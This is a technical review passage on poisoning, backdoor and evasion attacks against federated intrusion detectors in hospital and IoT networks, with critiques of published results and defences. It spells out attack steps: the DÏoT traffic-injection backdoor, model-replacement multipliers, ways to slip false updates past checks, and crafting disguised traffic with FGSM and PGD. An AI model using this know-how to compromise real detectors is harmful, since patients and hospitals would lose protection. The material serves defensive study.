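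A third method is to generate poisoned records. VagueGAN uses a generative adversarial network to turn a participant's real data into a poisoned version, and the participant then trains on that version as usual. The attacker doesn't have to choose which labels or columns to change.

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, compared label flipping, feature poisoning and VagueGAN on two general network datasets. One of ten participants was malicious, and the server used FedAvg. They conclude that feature poisoning is the most dangerous because it succeeds without lowering accuracy, while the other two methods are easy to detect. Their figures for label flipping on the first dataset make this hard to accept:

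| Attacker's labels flipped | Shared model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.80% |
| 1% | 4.28% |
| 3% | 96.80% |
| 5% | 77.39% |
| 10% | 3.20% |
| 25% | 92.04% |

Flipping 1% of one participant's labels changes only 0.1% of all the labels in the federation. It is very unlikely that this ruined the model while flipping three times as many did no harm.

The accuracies of 96.80% and 3.20% add up to exactly 100%, as one would expect if the network put every flow in a single class in each run and the larger class made up 96.8% of the test data. The average training loss without an attack was 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a model that always gives both classes a 50% chance. The network had apparently learned very little, so small random differences between runs could decide which class it chose for every flow.

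The evidence for feature poisoning has the same problem. With 1% of the attacker's records altered, the shared model had an accuracy of 96.42% and the attack had a "success rate" of 96.28%. For label flipping, Nowroozi and colleagues calculated the success rate by reversing the test labels and measuring accuracy. If they also measured accuracy for feature poisoning, but on altered test records, a high success rate would mean that the detector still classified those records correctly and the attack failed.

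VagueGAN reduced accuracy to between 12% and 29% on the first dataset, yet according to the paper's abstract, neither VagueGAN nor label flipping significantly affects accuracy. It isn't possible to tell from these results which of the three methods is most dangerous. Feature poisoning remains a reasonable concern because a compromised device can change the size, timing and content of its own traffic without access to the gateway.

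### The DÏoT backdoor

The attack on DÏoT by Nguyen and colleagues works this way. DÏoT, the detector for home networks, learns from unlabelled traffic that each gateway takes to be normal, so a compromised device can slip attack traffic into the training data:

1. The attacker takes over devices of one type, such as a particular weather station, behind several gateways.
2. Each device mixes small amounts of malicious traffic into its ordinary messages, preferably when it is already sending a lot.
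3. The gateway's current detector raises no alarm, so the gateway stores everything as training data.
4. The gateway trains its model and sends the update. The server averages it with the others and distributes the result.
5. The new model expects the malicious traffic, and every gateway that uses it will let that traffic pass, including gateways that never had a compromised device.

The attacker can inject a fair amount of malicious traffic before the gateway detects it, because DÏoT allows some anomalous packets before it raises an alarm. In a test with five types of device, detection began on average when malicious traffic reached 36.7% (±6.5 percentage points) of the benign volume.

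The team tested the attack with traffic from 46 consumer devices and from Mirai, the malware used in the original DÏoT study. In the main experiment, 100 simulated gateways trained a model for a weather station. When 20% of the gateways had a compromised device and the poisoned traffic was 35% of the benign volume, the model accepted all of the targeted attack traffic as normal. It also still accepted all of the benign traffic, so users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

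At 35%, some device types would probably have set off an alarm during the injection, since this is close to the average detection point. But the attack also worked at lower percentages. It succeeded completely at every share of affected gateways above 5% that the team tried.

DÏoT's alarm threshold may explain why so little poisoned data is enough. Malicious traffic equal to 35% of the benign traffic makes up about 26% of all traffic from the compromised devices. If a fifth of the gateways have such a device, about 5% of the federation's training data is malicious. DÏoT flags a packet only if its estimated probability is below 1%, so a model trained on data containing 5% attack traffic may give attack packets a high enough probability to avoid an alarm. (This is a rough estimate, because the probability also depends on the 20 preceding packets.) With 5% of gateways affected, the malicious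 share is about 1.3%, much closer to the threshold. By contrast, an attacker who flips labels in a supervised detector's training data may need to corrupt close to half of the examples of a class.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried two defences. The first sorted the gateways' models into two groups by their distance from one another and discarded the smaller group. With 25 of 100 gateways affected, it caught the attack when the poisoned traffic was 30% of the benign volume. At 20%, the poisoned models were so similar to the clean ones that the defence failed, and after three rounds all of the attack traffic passed. This defence would probably have stopped the main experiment's 35% attack, but an attacker who knows about it can evade it by injecting less traffic.

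The other defence, which limited the size of each update and added random noise to the combined model, also failed. When poisoned traffic was at least 20% of the benign volume, all attack traffic passed the detector after four rounds, even at the highest noise level. That noise level also caused false alarms, with the detector accepting only 94.2% of normal traffic.

The researchers suggested better ways to compare models, more sensitive detection while the attacker is injecting traffic, and filters for the gateway's training data. Filtering would counter the attack where it starts, but a gateway cannot easily filter out traffic that its own detector classifies as normal.

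According to Busnel and Lavaur, some later defenses, such as FLAME, still compare the participants' models, while others let participants test each other's models on their own data. Such testing would do little against this backdoor if the gateways had only normal traffic, because the poisoned model handled that traffic perfectly. The label-flipping studies described above give the attacker control of a participant's training labels, so they don't test whether a detector can withstand a compromised device behind an honest gateway.

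If the server detects a poisoned update from a hospital's gateway, it can protect the shared model by excluding the gateway, but the compromised device stays on the ward. The hospital would still have to find the device, and the detector it would normally use may already have learned to ignore that device.

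## What can an attacker do by sending false updates?

If the server takes a plain average, a single participant can replace the shared detector in one round by sending a greatly exaggerated update. A server that inspects the updates can spot this easily, so researchers have also designed false updates that resemble honest ones. These do less damage per round and usually need several compromised participants, so most are poorly suited to an attacker who has broken into only one hospital.

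### More power than bad data

An attacker who controls a hospital's training software can send updates that training on bad data alone would not produce. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the records. The attacker can also alter the finished parameters before sending them, and change tactics from round to round.

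The team compared the two kinds of attacker in a federation of 100 participants that classified photographs. The attackers tried to plant a backdoor that made the model mistake certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, for birds. An attacker who sent false updates from 1% of the participants did as well as one who corrupted the data of 20%. In a second test, about 80,000 participants trained a model to predict the next word of a sentence, and eight sending false updates were enough to make the backdoor work half the time. The paper's introduction says data poisoning would have taken 400 participants, but its results section gives 2.5%, or about 2,000.

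Some studies of intrusion detectors assume that this kind of attack cannot happen. In *WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can change traffic records but not the training process or the parameters. That fits an intruder who has reached a hospital's stored traffic but not its training server.

### Replacing the shared model

Suppose that n participants have equal weight, the shared value of a parameter is G, and the attacker wants it to be X. Late in training, the honest participants' changes are small and largely cancel out, so on average they return G. If the attacker sends a, the new shared value is

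((n − 1) × G + a) / n

Setting this equal to X and solving for a gives

a = G + n × (X − G)

The attacker multiplies the desired change by n because the server will divide it by n. With ten hospitals, G = 1.0 and X = 0.4, the desired change is −0.6, so the attacker sends 1.0 + 10 × (−0.6) = −5.0. If the other nine hospitals send 1.0, the average is (9 × 1.0 − 5.0) / 10 = 0.4, which equals X.

The attacker does this for every parameter at once. To find the values of X, they train a copy of the shared model on a mix of correctly labelled records and backdoor records, such as password-guessing traffic with an unusual packet size, labelled "benign". In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, one malicious participant in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. Data poisoning failed under the same conditions.

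Under FedAvg, the multiplier is one divided by the attacker's weight, as the derivation in *PFAttack* (2024) shows. For the three hospitals in the earlier example, with the same G and X:

| Compromised hospital | Weight | Multiplier | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 3.33 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | −5.0 |

An attacker at a large hospital needs to exaggerate the false update only slightly, which makes it harder to notice. A small hospital can gain the same advantage by overstating its number of records. If hospital C claims 90,000 records instead of 1,000, its weight rises to 0.91 and it needs to send an update of only 0.34.

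In practice, honest updates may not cancel out. If each of the other nine hospitals still moves the parameter by +0.05, the new value is 0.445 instead of 0.4. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that honest updates did not cancel out in its experiments, so they used an adjustable multiplier between 1 and n. A multiplier of 5 instead of 10 would move the shared value only halfway, to 0.7. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors often worked well even with a reduced multiplier, which also makes the update less conspicuous. An attacker who doesn't know n can raise the multiplier each round and test how well the backdoor works.

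*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement unrealistic because it typically requires privileged access and precise control over the aggregation. The derivation doesn't support the claim about precise control, because attackers need only a rough estimate of their own weight in the aggregation. A member of a ten-hospital federation can make that estimate from the number of members.

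A more serious obstacle is that −5.0 stands out among nine values close to 1.0. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe two ways around this. If the server caps the size of updates, the attacker scales the update up to the cap and no further. If the server uses a more elaborate check, the attacker trains the model to pass it by minimising

α × (error on ordinary and backdoor records) + (1 − α) × (abnormality)

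where "abnormality" is whatever the server measures, such as the distance from the current shared model. A smaller α makes the update look more normal but may weaken the backdoor. The attacker has to know or guess what the server checks.

### Small shifts within the honest spread

Honest participants never send identical updates, and Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, use this variation as cover. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values from the updates that their own compromised participants would have sent. They then all send

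μ + z × σ

with z small enough that some honest values are even more extreme.

Suppose 24 of 50 participants are malicious and the server uses the median. If two honest participants send values above the attackers' value, 26 of the 50 values are at or above it, and the attackers' value becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues therefore choose the z that only 2 in 50 values exceed, which is 1.75. This is too high, because only 26 participants are honest and on average just one of them would send a value above it. Counting only the honest participants gives a z of about 1.4. In their experiments, they used at most 1.5.

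The same formula allows only a small deviation in a small federation. With two malicious hospitals out of ten, z is 0.25, and with one it is zero. A single malicious hospital also can't estimate the spread of updates from its one update. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, points out that the attack assumes participants have similar data and normally distributed parameters. Hospitals with different devices may not meet these conditions.

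Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on photographs, with 20% of participants malicious and z = 1. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack reduced it by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean (which discards the most extreme values of each parameter) and 66% with Krum (which adopts the one update closest to its neighbours). These must be relative reductions, because accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6%. Averaging did best because the honest majority diluted the shift to 0.2 standard deviations. Krum often picked the malicious update, which was close to the middle on every parameter.

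Even smaller shifts can plant a backdoor. With 24% of participants malicious and z = 0.2, the model misclassified 81% to 95% of photographs containing the attackers' pattern when the server used any of three defences, but only 7% with plain averaging. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because a single participant can defeat it through model replacement.

### Updates aimed at a known rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. Let w be the model that the server would compute without the attack and w′ the model it computes with it. The vector s contains +1 for each parameter that would have risen in this round and −1 for each that would have fallen. The attackers choose their updates to maximise

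s · (w − w′)

so that every parameter moves as far as possible in the wrong direction. The best way to do this depends on the aggregation rule.

Suppose the server combines five participants' values for a parameter using a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The parameter was 1.0, and four honest participants send 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. If the fifth honestly sends 1.2, the result is 1.23. If it sends 1.05 instead, the server discards 1.05 and 1.4, and the result is 1.20. The false value is not included in the average, but it lowers the result because the server discards it instead of 1.1. The effect on one parameter is tiny, but the attackers repeat it for all parameters in every round.

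Against Krum, the attackers create a false update by moving the current shared model in the wrong direction, as far as they can while Krum still selects the result. One compromised participant sends this update and the others send near-copies, so that it has the close neighbours Krum selects for.

Fang and colleagues simulated 100 participants, 20 of them compromised, and trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. These are the resulting error rates:

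| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Crafted updates, own data only | Crafted updates, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Attackers with full knowledge can see every honest participant's data and model, which is unrealistic but gives an upper limit on the damage they can do. Against Krum, attackers who saw only their own participants' data did almost as much damage. The advantage of crafted updates over label flipping varies. On a set of 569 breast-tumour records, label flipping raised Krum's error rate from 0.03 to 0.14, and crafted updates raised it to 0.17.

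A single attacker can also defeat Krum. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one malicious participant in a federation of ten doubled its update, and Krum selected that update in 34 of 40 rounds. But the model became so inaccurate that operators would almost certainly have noticed the attack.

### Limits based on distance

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, use the distances between honest updates to decide how far a false one can stray. The attackers start from the average honest update and add a push of size γ in a harmful direction, usually the opposite of the average. The two versions of the attack set different limits on γ, which *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) summarises:

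- **Min-Max** uses the largest γ that keeps the false update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- **Min-Sum** adds up the squared distances from the false update to all honest ones. This sum may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. Researchers still use the pair's attacks to test defences, including in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026).

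*FedReview* (2024), by contrast, found both attacks ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence. The reason follows from the formula. If the average honest update is Δ and the push is in the opposite direction, the attackers send

(1 − γ / ‖Δ‖) × Δ

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. When γ is half this length, the false update is still half an honest one. Attackers with 20% of the weight would slow that round's progress by 10% without reversing it. To stop progress completely, they would need a γ five times the length of Δ, which the limits allow only if honest updates disagree strongly. (The formula in *FedGraM* (2025) has two minus signs that cancel, so an attacker who followed it would speed up the training.)

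*FedReview* notes that earlier tests usually looked at single gradients or very short local training. Hospitals that go through their records several times per round would send larger updates. If their data are similar, the updates should mostly point the same way and leave attackers little room, though uneven data leave them more.

### The same push every round

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *PoisonedFL* that earlier attacks are weaker than they could be because malicious participants coordinate only within each round. The attackers may push a parameter up in one round and down in the next, cancelling their own effect. *PoisonedFL* keeps the false updates consistent over many rounds and doesn't require knowledge of honest participants' updates or data.

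An attacker can move a parameter further by pushing it in the same direction every round than by changing direction at random. If each push has size d and a random direction, the parameter's typical distance from the start after T rounds is √T × d. If the direction stays the same, the distance is T × d. After 100 rounds, a push of 0.01 per round adds up to about 0.1 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. These figures ignore the honest participants, whose training would pull the parameter back. A server that examines each round separately sees the same small push in both cases.

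*XFED* also removes the need for malicious participants to coordinate with each other. Both developments matter for hospitals, where an intruder is unlikely to control several members or see the others' updates.

### Tests on intrusion detectors

Most of these results come from images and text. Phan, Nghi and colleagues (2026), in *PenTiDef*, tested several update attacks on a detector that separates attacks from normal traffic. They used Edge-IIoTset and CIC-IDS2018, a general network dataset, with 20 participants and ten rounds. The attackers took part from the first round to the last. With four malicious participants and no defence, the scores were:

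| Attack | CIC-IDS2018, even data | CIC-IDS2018, uneven data | Edge-IIoTset, even data | Edge-IIoTset, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Scaled parameters | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Aimed at Krum | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Aimed at the median | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The tables don't name the metric. If it is accuracy, the attacked detectors did worse on Edge-IIoTset than a program that never raised an alarm, which would score about 0.71.

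Label flipping did about as much damage here as the false updates, which seems to contradict the earlier results. But the attacks designed to defeat Krum and the median were tested on an undefended server, which presumably used neither. The scaling attack was also cruder than model replacement, because it multiplied the entire model rather than its difference from the shared model. The tables have no scores for an undefended detector that wasn't under attack, so some of the loss on uneven data may come from the data rather than the attacks.

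The same study also reports odd results for its four targeted attacks. On Edge-IIoTset with even data, each attack's undefended score is the same whether two, four or eight participants are malicious. The backdoor score, for example, is 0.59 each time. Four times as many attackers should have made at least some difference, so these figures need checking.

Al-Sharo and colleagues also tested scaled updates and found them the most damaging of their three attacks. Neither team tested Min-Max, Min-Sum or multi-round attacks, or small shifts that stay within the spread of honest clients' updates.

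Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are harder to detect. Phan and colleagues say targeted attacks are, while *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* cites research that found untargeted attacks harder. The answer probably depends on what the server checks. Checking the parameters might catch an exaggerated backdoor update but miss a small shift meant to ruin the detector, while testing accuracy would tend to catch the shift but miss the backdoor.

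### Free-riding and false reports

An attacker can also lie about the numbers that accompany an update, such as the reported loss that determines half of each participant's weight in Al-Sharo and colleagues' aggregation rule. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C had losses of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, and C's weight was 0.12. Suppose C now claims a loss of 0.001:

- The values of 1/loss become 10, 20 and 1,000, so C's share of them is 0.97.
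- C's weight is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.97 = 0.54.

C holds a tenth of the records but now supplies more than half of the average. Its weight can't exceed 0.55, however small a loss it reports, because the other half of the rule depends on record counts. But C can also falsify its record count.

It can then send random parameters, and the server will give them more weight in the detector than A's and B's combined. Al-Sharo and colleagues call this a free-rider attack. In their tests, it hurt their own aggregation rule more than FedAvg when the server did not filter updates.

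The name "free-rider" is a little misleading, because random parameters would damage the detector that a genuine free-rider wants to use. A free-rider would do better to return the shared model unchanged. If ten hospitals' updates were averaged with equal weight, this would reduce each round's progress by about a tenth, which is unfair to the others but not dangerous. A participant that sends random parameters and reports a very low loss is either malfunctioning badly or trying to do harm.

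### What this would take in a hospital

To send a false update, an intruder must control the gateway or server that trains the model, or steal the credentials it uses to report to the federation. The intruder also needs some skill in machine learning, although model replacement requires little more than training a model in the ordinary way and multiplying the update.

An intruder in a single hospital can see each new shared model. If the server takes a plain average, they can subtract their own contribution to get the average of the others' updates, but only after the round is over. They can't see how much the individual updates differed, which they would need to know for the small-shift, Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks. They could estimate this by splitting the hospital's records into several parts and training on each, though the estimate would be poor if the other hospitals have different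 devices.

Model replacement and false reports are therefore the most practical methods for such an intruder, and both can work in one round. This weakens Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that update poisoning is impractical between organisations because the intruder would have to stay hidden for a long time. A few days of access might be enough if the right round takes place in that time.

### How long the damage lasts

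After the attack, honest participants keep training the model and may overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed a word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds. Backdoors planted very early soon disappeared, because the honest updates were still large and had much in common. Those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time, since by then the honest updates mostly cancelled out and had less effect on the parameters that held the backdoor.

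How long a backdoor lasts also depends on its trigger. The backdoor for green cars faded sooner than the one for cars in front of striped walls, probably because green cars looked more like the honest participants' pictures. By the same logic, a backdoor triggered by a packet size that no honest hospital's devices produce would last longest, because nothing in the other hospitals' data would correct it. Attackers can also train the backdoor with a low learning rate, which keeps their model close to the shared one and helps the backdoor last.

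When the server selects participants at random, an attacker has to wait to be chosen. If the server chooses 100 of 80,000 phones per round, a single malicious phone waits 800 rounds on average, but if it chooses six of ten hospitals, a single compromised hospital waits fewer than two. Random selection offers some protection against attacks that need a false update in every round, because the model can partly recover whenever the attacker is left out.

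The last rounds are the most dangerous if the federation trains for a fixed period and then installs the result. No honest training follows a backdoor planted in round 50 of 50, so it stays until the hospitals retrain or replace the detector. If six of ten hospitals are chosen each round, a compromised one has a 60% chance of being in the final round and a 94% chance of being in at least one of the last three.

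## How can an attack slip past a detector that was trained honestly?

An attacker who can't influence the training can still try evasion, which means disguising an attack's traffic so that the trained detector misses it. Tiny changes to a table of flow features can ruin a neural network's accuracy, but many of these changes are impossible in real traffic, and detectors did much better in a test that excluded most of them. Federation makes evasion easier because anyone who breaks into one participant's system gets an exact copy of the detector to practise on.

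### Finding the right changes

A detector might double one feature of a network flow, subtract a second and raise an alarm if the result is above 1. Both features are scaled so that typical values lie between 0 and 1. An attack flow with the values (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and sets off the alarm. If the attacker lowers the first feature by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, the flow scores 2 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9 and passes.

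Neither change would have been enough alone. Shifting every feature by ε in the harmful direction lowers a linear detector's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here the drop is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With 40 features whose weights are all 1 or −1, a shift of 0.015 in each would lower the score by the same amount, so a detector with many inputs can be sensitive to changes too small to notice.

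The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds such shifts for any model whose gradients the attacker can calculate. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give it as

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where x is the record, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how the error would change if each feature changed slightly, and the method uses only its signs. In the example, the error on the attack flow grows as the score falls, so the signs are (−1, +1), and an ε of 0.2 gives (0.8, 0.7).

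Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. In the notation of Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, slightly simplified, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL))

where L is again the error, α is the step size and Π moves the record back if it has strayed beyond the permitted distance from the original. With steps of 0.05 and a limit of 0.2 per feature, the example reaches (0.8, 0.7) after four steps and stays there. PGD has no advantage over FGSM on a linear detector. In a neural network, however, the gradient changes from point to point, so recalculating it usually leads to a more effective change.

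The review *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* cites a neural detector whose accuracy fell from 98.11% to 54% under FGSM and to 45% under a method that repeats FGSM in small steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the detector's classification, reduced accuracy to 36%. These figures are of little use to a hospital unless real packets could produce the altered records.

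### From a feature table to real packets

An attacker can't type new numbers into the detector's table. They can only send different packets, from which the hospital's software then calculates the features. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort common flow features by how much control an outside attacker has over them:

| Control | Features |
|---|---|
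| Direct | Duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Indirect | Total packets, total bytes, packets per second |
| None | Packets and bytes received, protocol, port numbers |

Many features depend on one another. For example, *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) calculates the average packet size as

(bytes sent + bytes received) / (packets sent + packets received)

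Suppose a device sends ten packets of 500 bytes and receives ten of 100 bytes, so the average packet is 300 bytes. If the attacker pads each outgoing packet with 20 bytes, the average rises to 310 bytes and the total rises from 6,000 to 6,200. A record with the new average but the old total and packet counts could not come from a real flow. Basic FGSM can easily produce such records because it treats every column as independent. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests five attacks that are unconstrained in this way and acknowledges the problem.

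Attackers sometimes have more control than the table suggests. They can reduce the number of replies they receive by sending fewer requests. If a hacked monitor sends stolen data to the attacker's own server, the attacker controls both ends of the exchange.

The altered attack also has to work. The SYN flood in the first section's example sent 19,800 packets per second. At half that rate it would still look like a flood, and at 20 per second it might pass as normal but would no longer overwhelm anything. But a password guesser can wait a minute between attempts, and a false glucose reading takes only one message. Attacks that need little traffic are therefore much easier to disguise than floods.

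*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues, who described four limits on real attacks. The attacker must be able to make the change, the attack must still work, the change must survive the detector's preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Success rates measured on feature tables therefore tend to overstate what an attacker can achieve.

Bunzel and Siwakoti tested an existing attack, PANDA, whose effect was almost entirely lost in preprocessing. PANDA turns 235 packets into a square image with one row per packet, then applies FGSM to the 32 columns that encode the time between packets. The altered image changed the detector's score as intended, but when the researchers saved it as packets and read them back, the score returned almost to its original, malicious level. They explain that the times had to be whole microseconds and could not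 run backwards. Another reason may be the size of the change. Each column holds a single bit, and the ε of 0.5 that worked best moves a bit from 0 or 1 to exactly 0.5, a value that no packet can contain.

Some attacks avoid this problem by working with packets from the start. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes one that changes the timing of malicious traffic and inserts extra packets, but the attacker must know which features the detector calculates. Debicha and colleagues also report evading Internet of Things detectors while respecting the limits in their table.

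### How much disguise does a detector withstand?

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a general intrusion detection dataset. The attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets, and could change a typical feature by at most a factor of about two. Zaro rounded whole-number features and kept minimums below averages and averages below maximums. The attack on neural networks used PGD with full access to the model. Decision trees have no useful gradients, so Zaro attacked them by trying many values for each feature.

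In a separate test, Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and measured how many of its flows the detector caught. These are the results at a false-positive rate of about 1%:

| Detector | Known attacks, disguised | Unknown attacks, undisguised |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Transformer | about 95% | 22.8% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |

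The disguise barely affected the tree-based detectors, which caught at least 99% of attacks even when the attacker could change a typical feature fivefold. This may be because a tree's output changes only if a feature crosses one of its thresholds, and crossing a few thresholds rarely changes the forest's overall vote.

The results in the first column may be somewhat optimistic, because training and test flows could come from the same attack session. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the convolutional network caught only 80.3% of disguised attacks, while both tree-based detectors still caught more than 98%. None of the detectors was trained with federated learning.

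For a hospital, an attack that nobody in the federation has seen may therefore be more dangerous than a familiar one in disguise.

### Every participant has a practice copy

An outsider has to prepare an evasion attack without seeing the detector. In the attack described by Debicha and colleagues, the attacker collects public information about the target, builds a similar network, records its traffic and trains a substitute detector. The attacker then disguises the attack traffic to fool the substitute, hoping it will also fool the real detector. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

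In a federation, an intruder at a single gateway can skip all of this. As *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out, the server broadcasts the model, so any malicious participant may have full access to it. The intruder can test thousands of disguised versions of an attack on the copy without setting off an alarm. The gateway's recorded traffic also shows what normal traffic looks like on that network.

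The intruder can follow the training protocol perfectly and send honest updates, so the server has no way to notice the attack, and rules that filter false updates don't help. Expelling the hospital doesn't help either. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* that the attacker may be a former participant, whose old copy of the detector could remain useful until the detector has changed substantially.

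Kim and colleagues measured the insider's advantage in federations of 40 participants, using PGD. On photographs of faces, the shared model's accuracy was 78% without an attack, 13% against an outsider and 0% against an insider. On news articles, the corresponding figures were 61%, 25% and 0%. A real outsider would probably do worse, because the one in this experiment had a substitute model that was also trained with FedAvg.

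These tests did not limit the changes to what a network would allow, so a hospital's detector would not necessarily fall to 0%. They do show that an exact copy of the detector helps an attacker more than a good imitation does.

Giving participants different models reduces the attacker's advantage. Xiong and colleagues found that images altered to fool one participant's model worked best against the models of participants with similar data. (Their printed proof measures the difference between two participants by adding up the signed differences between their class shares, which always gives zero because each set of shares adds up to one. Their experiments avoid this error by using absolute differences.) DÏoT's separate models offer little protection, since all gateways with the same type of device share a model.

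A hospital could also choose its own alarm threshold and keep it secret. The disguised flow in the two-feature example scores 0.9, so a hospital with a threshold of 0.8 would still catch it. But a lower threshold produces more false alarms, and a cautious attacker would aim for a score well below the usual threshold.

### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered records with their correct labels. Kim and colleagues write the aim as

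min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part finds the change δ, within the permitted set S, that causes the largest error. The outer part chooses the parameters that make this worst-case error as small as possible on average (E). In a federation, each participant does both during local training:

1. It takes a batch of its own records and alters some of them with PGD, using its current copy of the model.
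2. It keeps the correct labels, so a disguised port scan is still a port scan.
3. It trains on the original and altered records and sends its update as usual.

The two-feature detector shows why this can reduce ordinary accuracy. Catching the flow at (0.8, 0.7) without changing the detector's weights would require lowering its threshold below 0.9. Every benign flow that scores between the new threshold and 1 would then set off a false alarm.

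The method also takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues altered half of the records, using ten steps of PGD on each. A step takes roughly as much work as one ordinary training pass over the record, so training would take about six times as much computation if a gateway prepared new examples every time it went through its data. To save work, Kim and colleagues renew the examples only occasionally and let well-equipped participants prepare more of them than weak ones do.

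Their results on photographs of objects show how much protection this buys:

| Training | No attack | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 2% | 0% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| Each participant alone | 38% | 38% | 33% |
| Personalised models with adversarial training | 66% | 62% | 48% |

Adversarial training almost neutralised attacks by the outsider, but not those by the insider, who designs the changes on the hardened model. On the news articles, FedAvg with adversarial training still scored 0% against an insider. Personalised models, which share some knowledge but differ between participants, resisted the insider better but were less accurate when there was no attack.

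Uneven data also weaken the defence. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests on photographs, accuracy under attack after adversarial training was 81.57% when participants had similar data but only 47.52% when their data were uneven. The training lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point in both cases, much less than in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Adversarial training may also protect a detector only against the kinds of change used in that training. *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* cites a detector whose accuracy after adversarial training was about 98.7% under the FGSM and PGD attacks but 71.56% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gains can also be small. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, another review, cites a study in which retraining on altered records recovered only about 6% for a random forest and 11% for a single decision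 tree.

### Tests on federated detectors

Ennaji, El Hajla and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially robust federated deep learning models for intrusion detection in IoT*, trained a small neural network on Edge-IIoTset with five participants, even data and two rounds. Half of the training records were altered with PGD at an ε of 0.3. The scores on ordinary traffic were:

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
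|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.89% | 95.19% | 89.20% |
| Adversarial | 91.23% | 91.32% | 89.79% |

The 91.23% in the abstract of Ennaji and colleagues' paper is not the accuracy under attack. Under PGD, the hardened model lost accuracy much more slowly than the normal one, whose accuracy approached zero as the changes to the inputs grew. Ennaji and colleagues write that precision increased, but their figures show that it fell by almost four percentage points, and some classes became harder to detect.

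The team took its ε from image-recognition research, where the aim was to keep pictures recognisable. It describes no limits on which columns PGD may change, so many of the altered records may represent traffic that could not occur. It also did not measure the extra computation, although it intended the training to run on local devices.

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in Healthcare Networks*, Bishnu, Raihan and colleagues (2026) simulated ten hospitals training a detector for 50 rounds with FedAvg. The detector combines a convolutional network with an LSTM, which processes sequences. They report accuracy above 90% under FGSM and PGD attacks. But they acknowledge that their three datasets, KDD-CUP 99 (from 1999), NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, contain no healthcare traffic.

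The attacks were also weak. Bishnu and colleagues used an ε of 0.01, which would lower the score in the two-feature example only from 1.5 to 1.47. They describe the detector as robust even under "strong perturbations", but heavy random noise did more damage than either attack.

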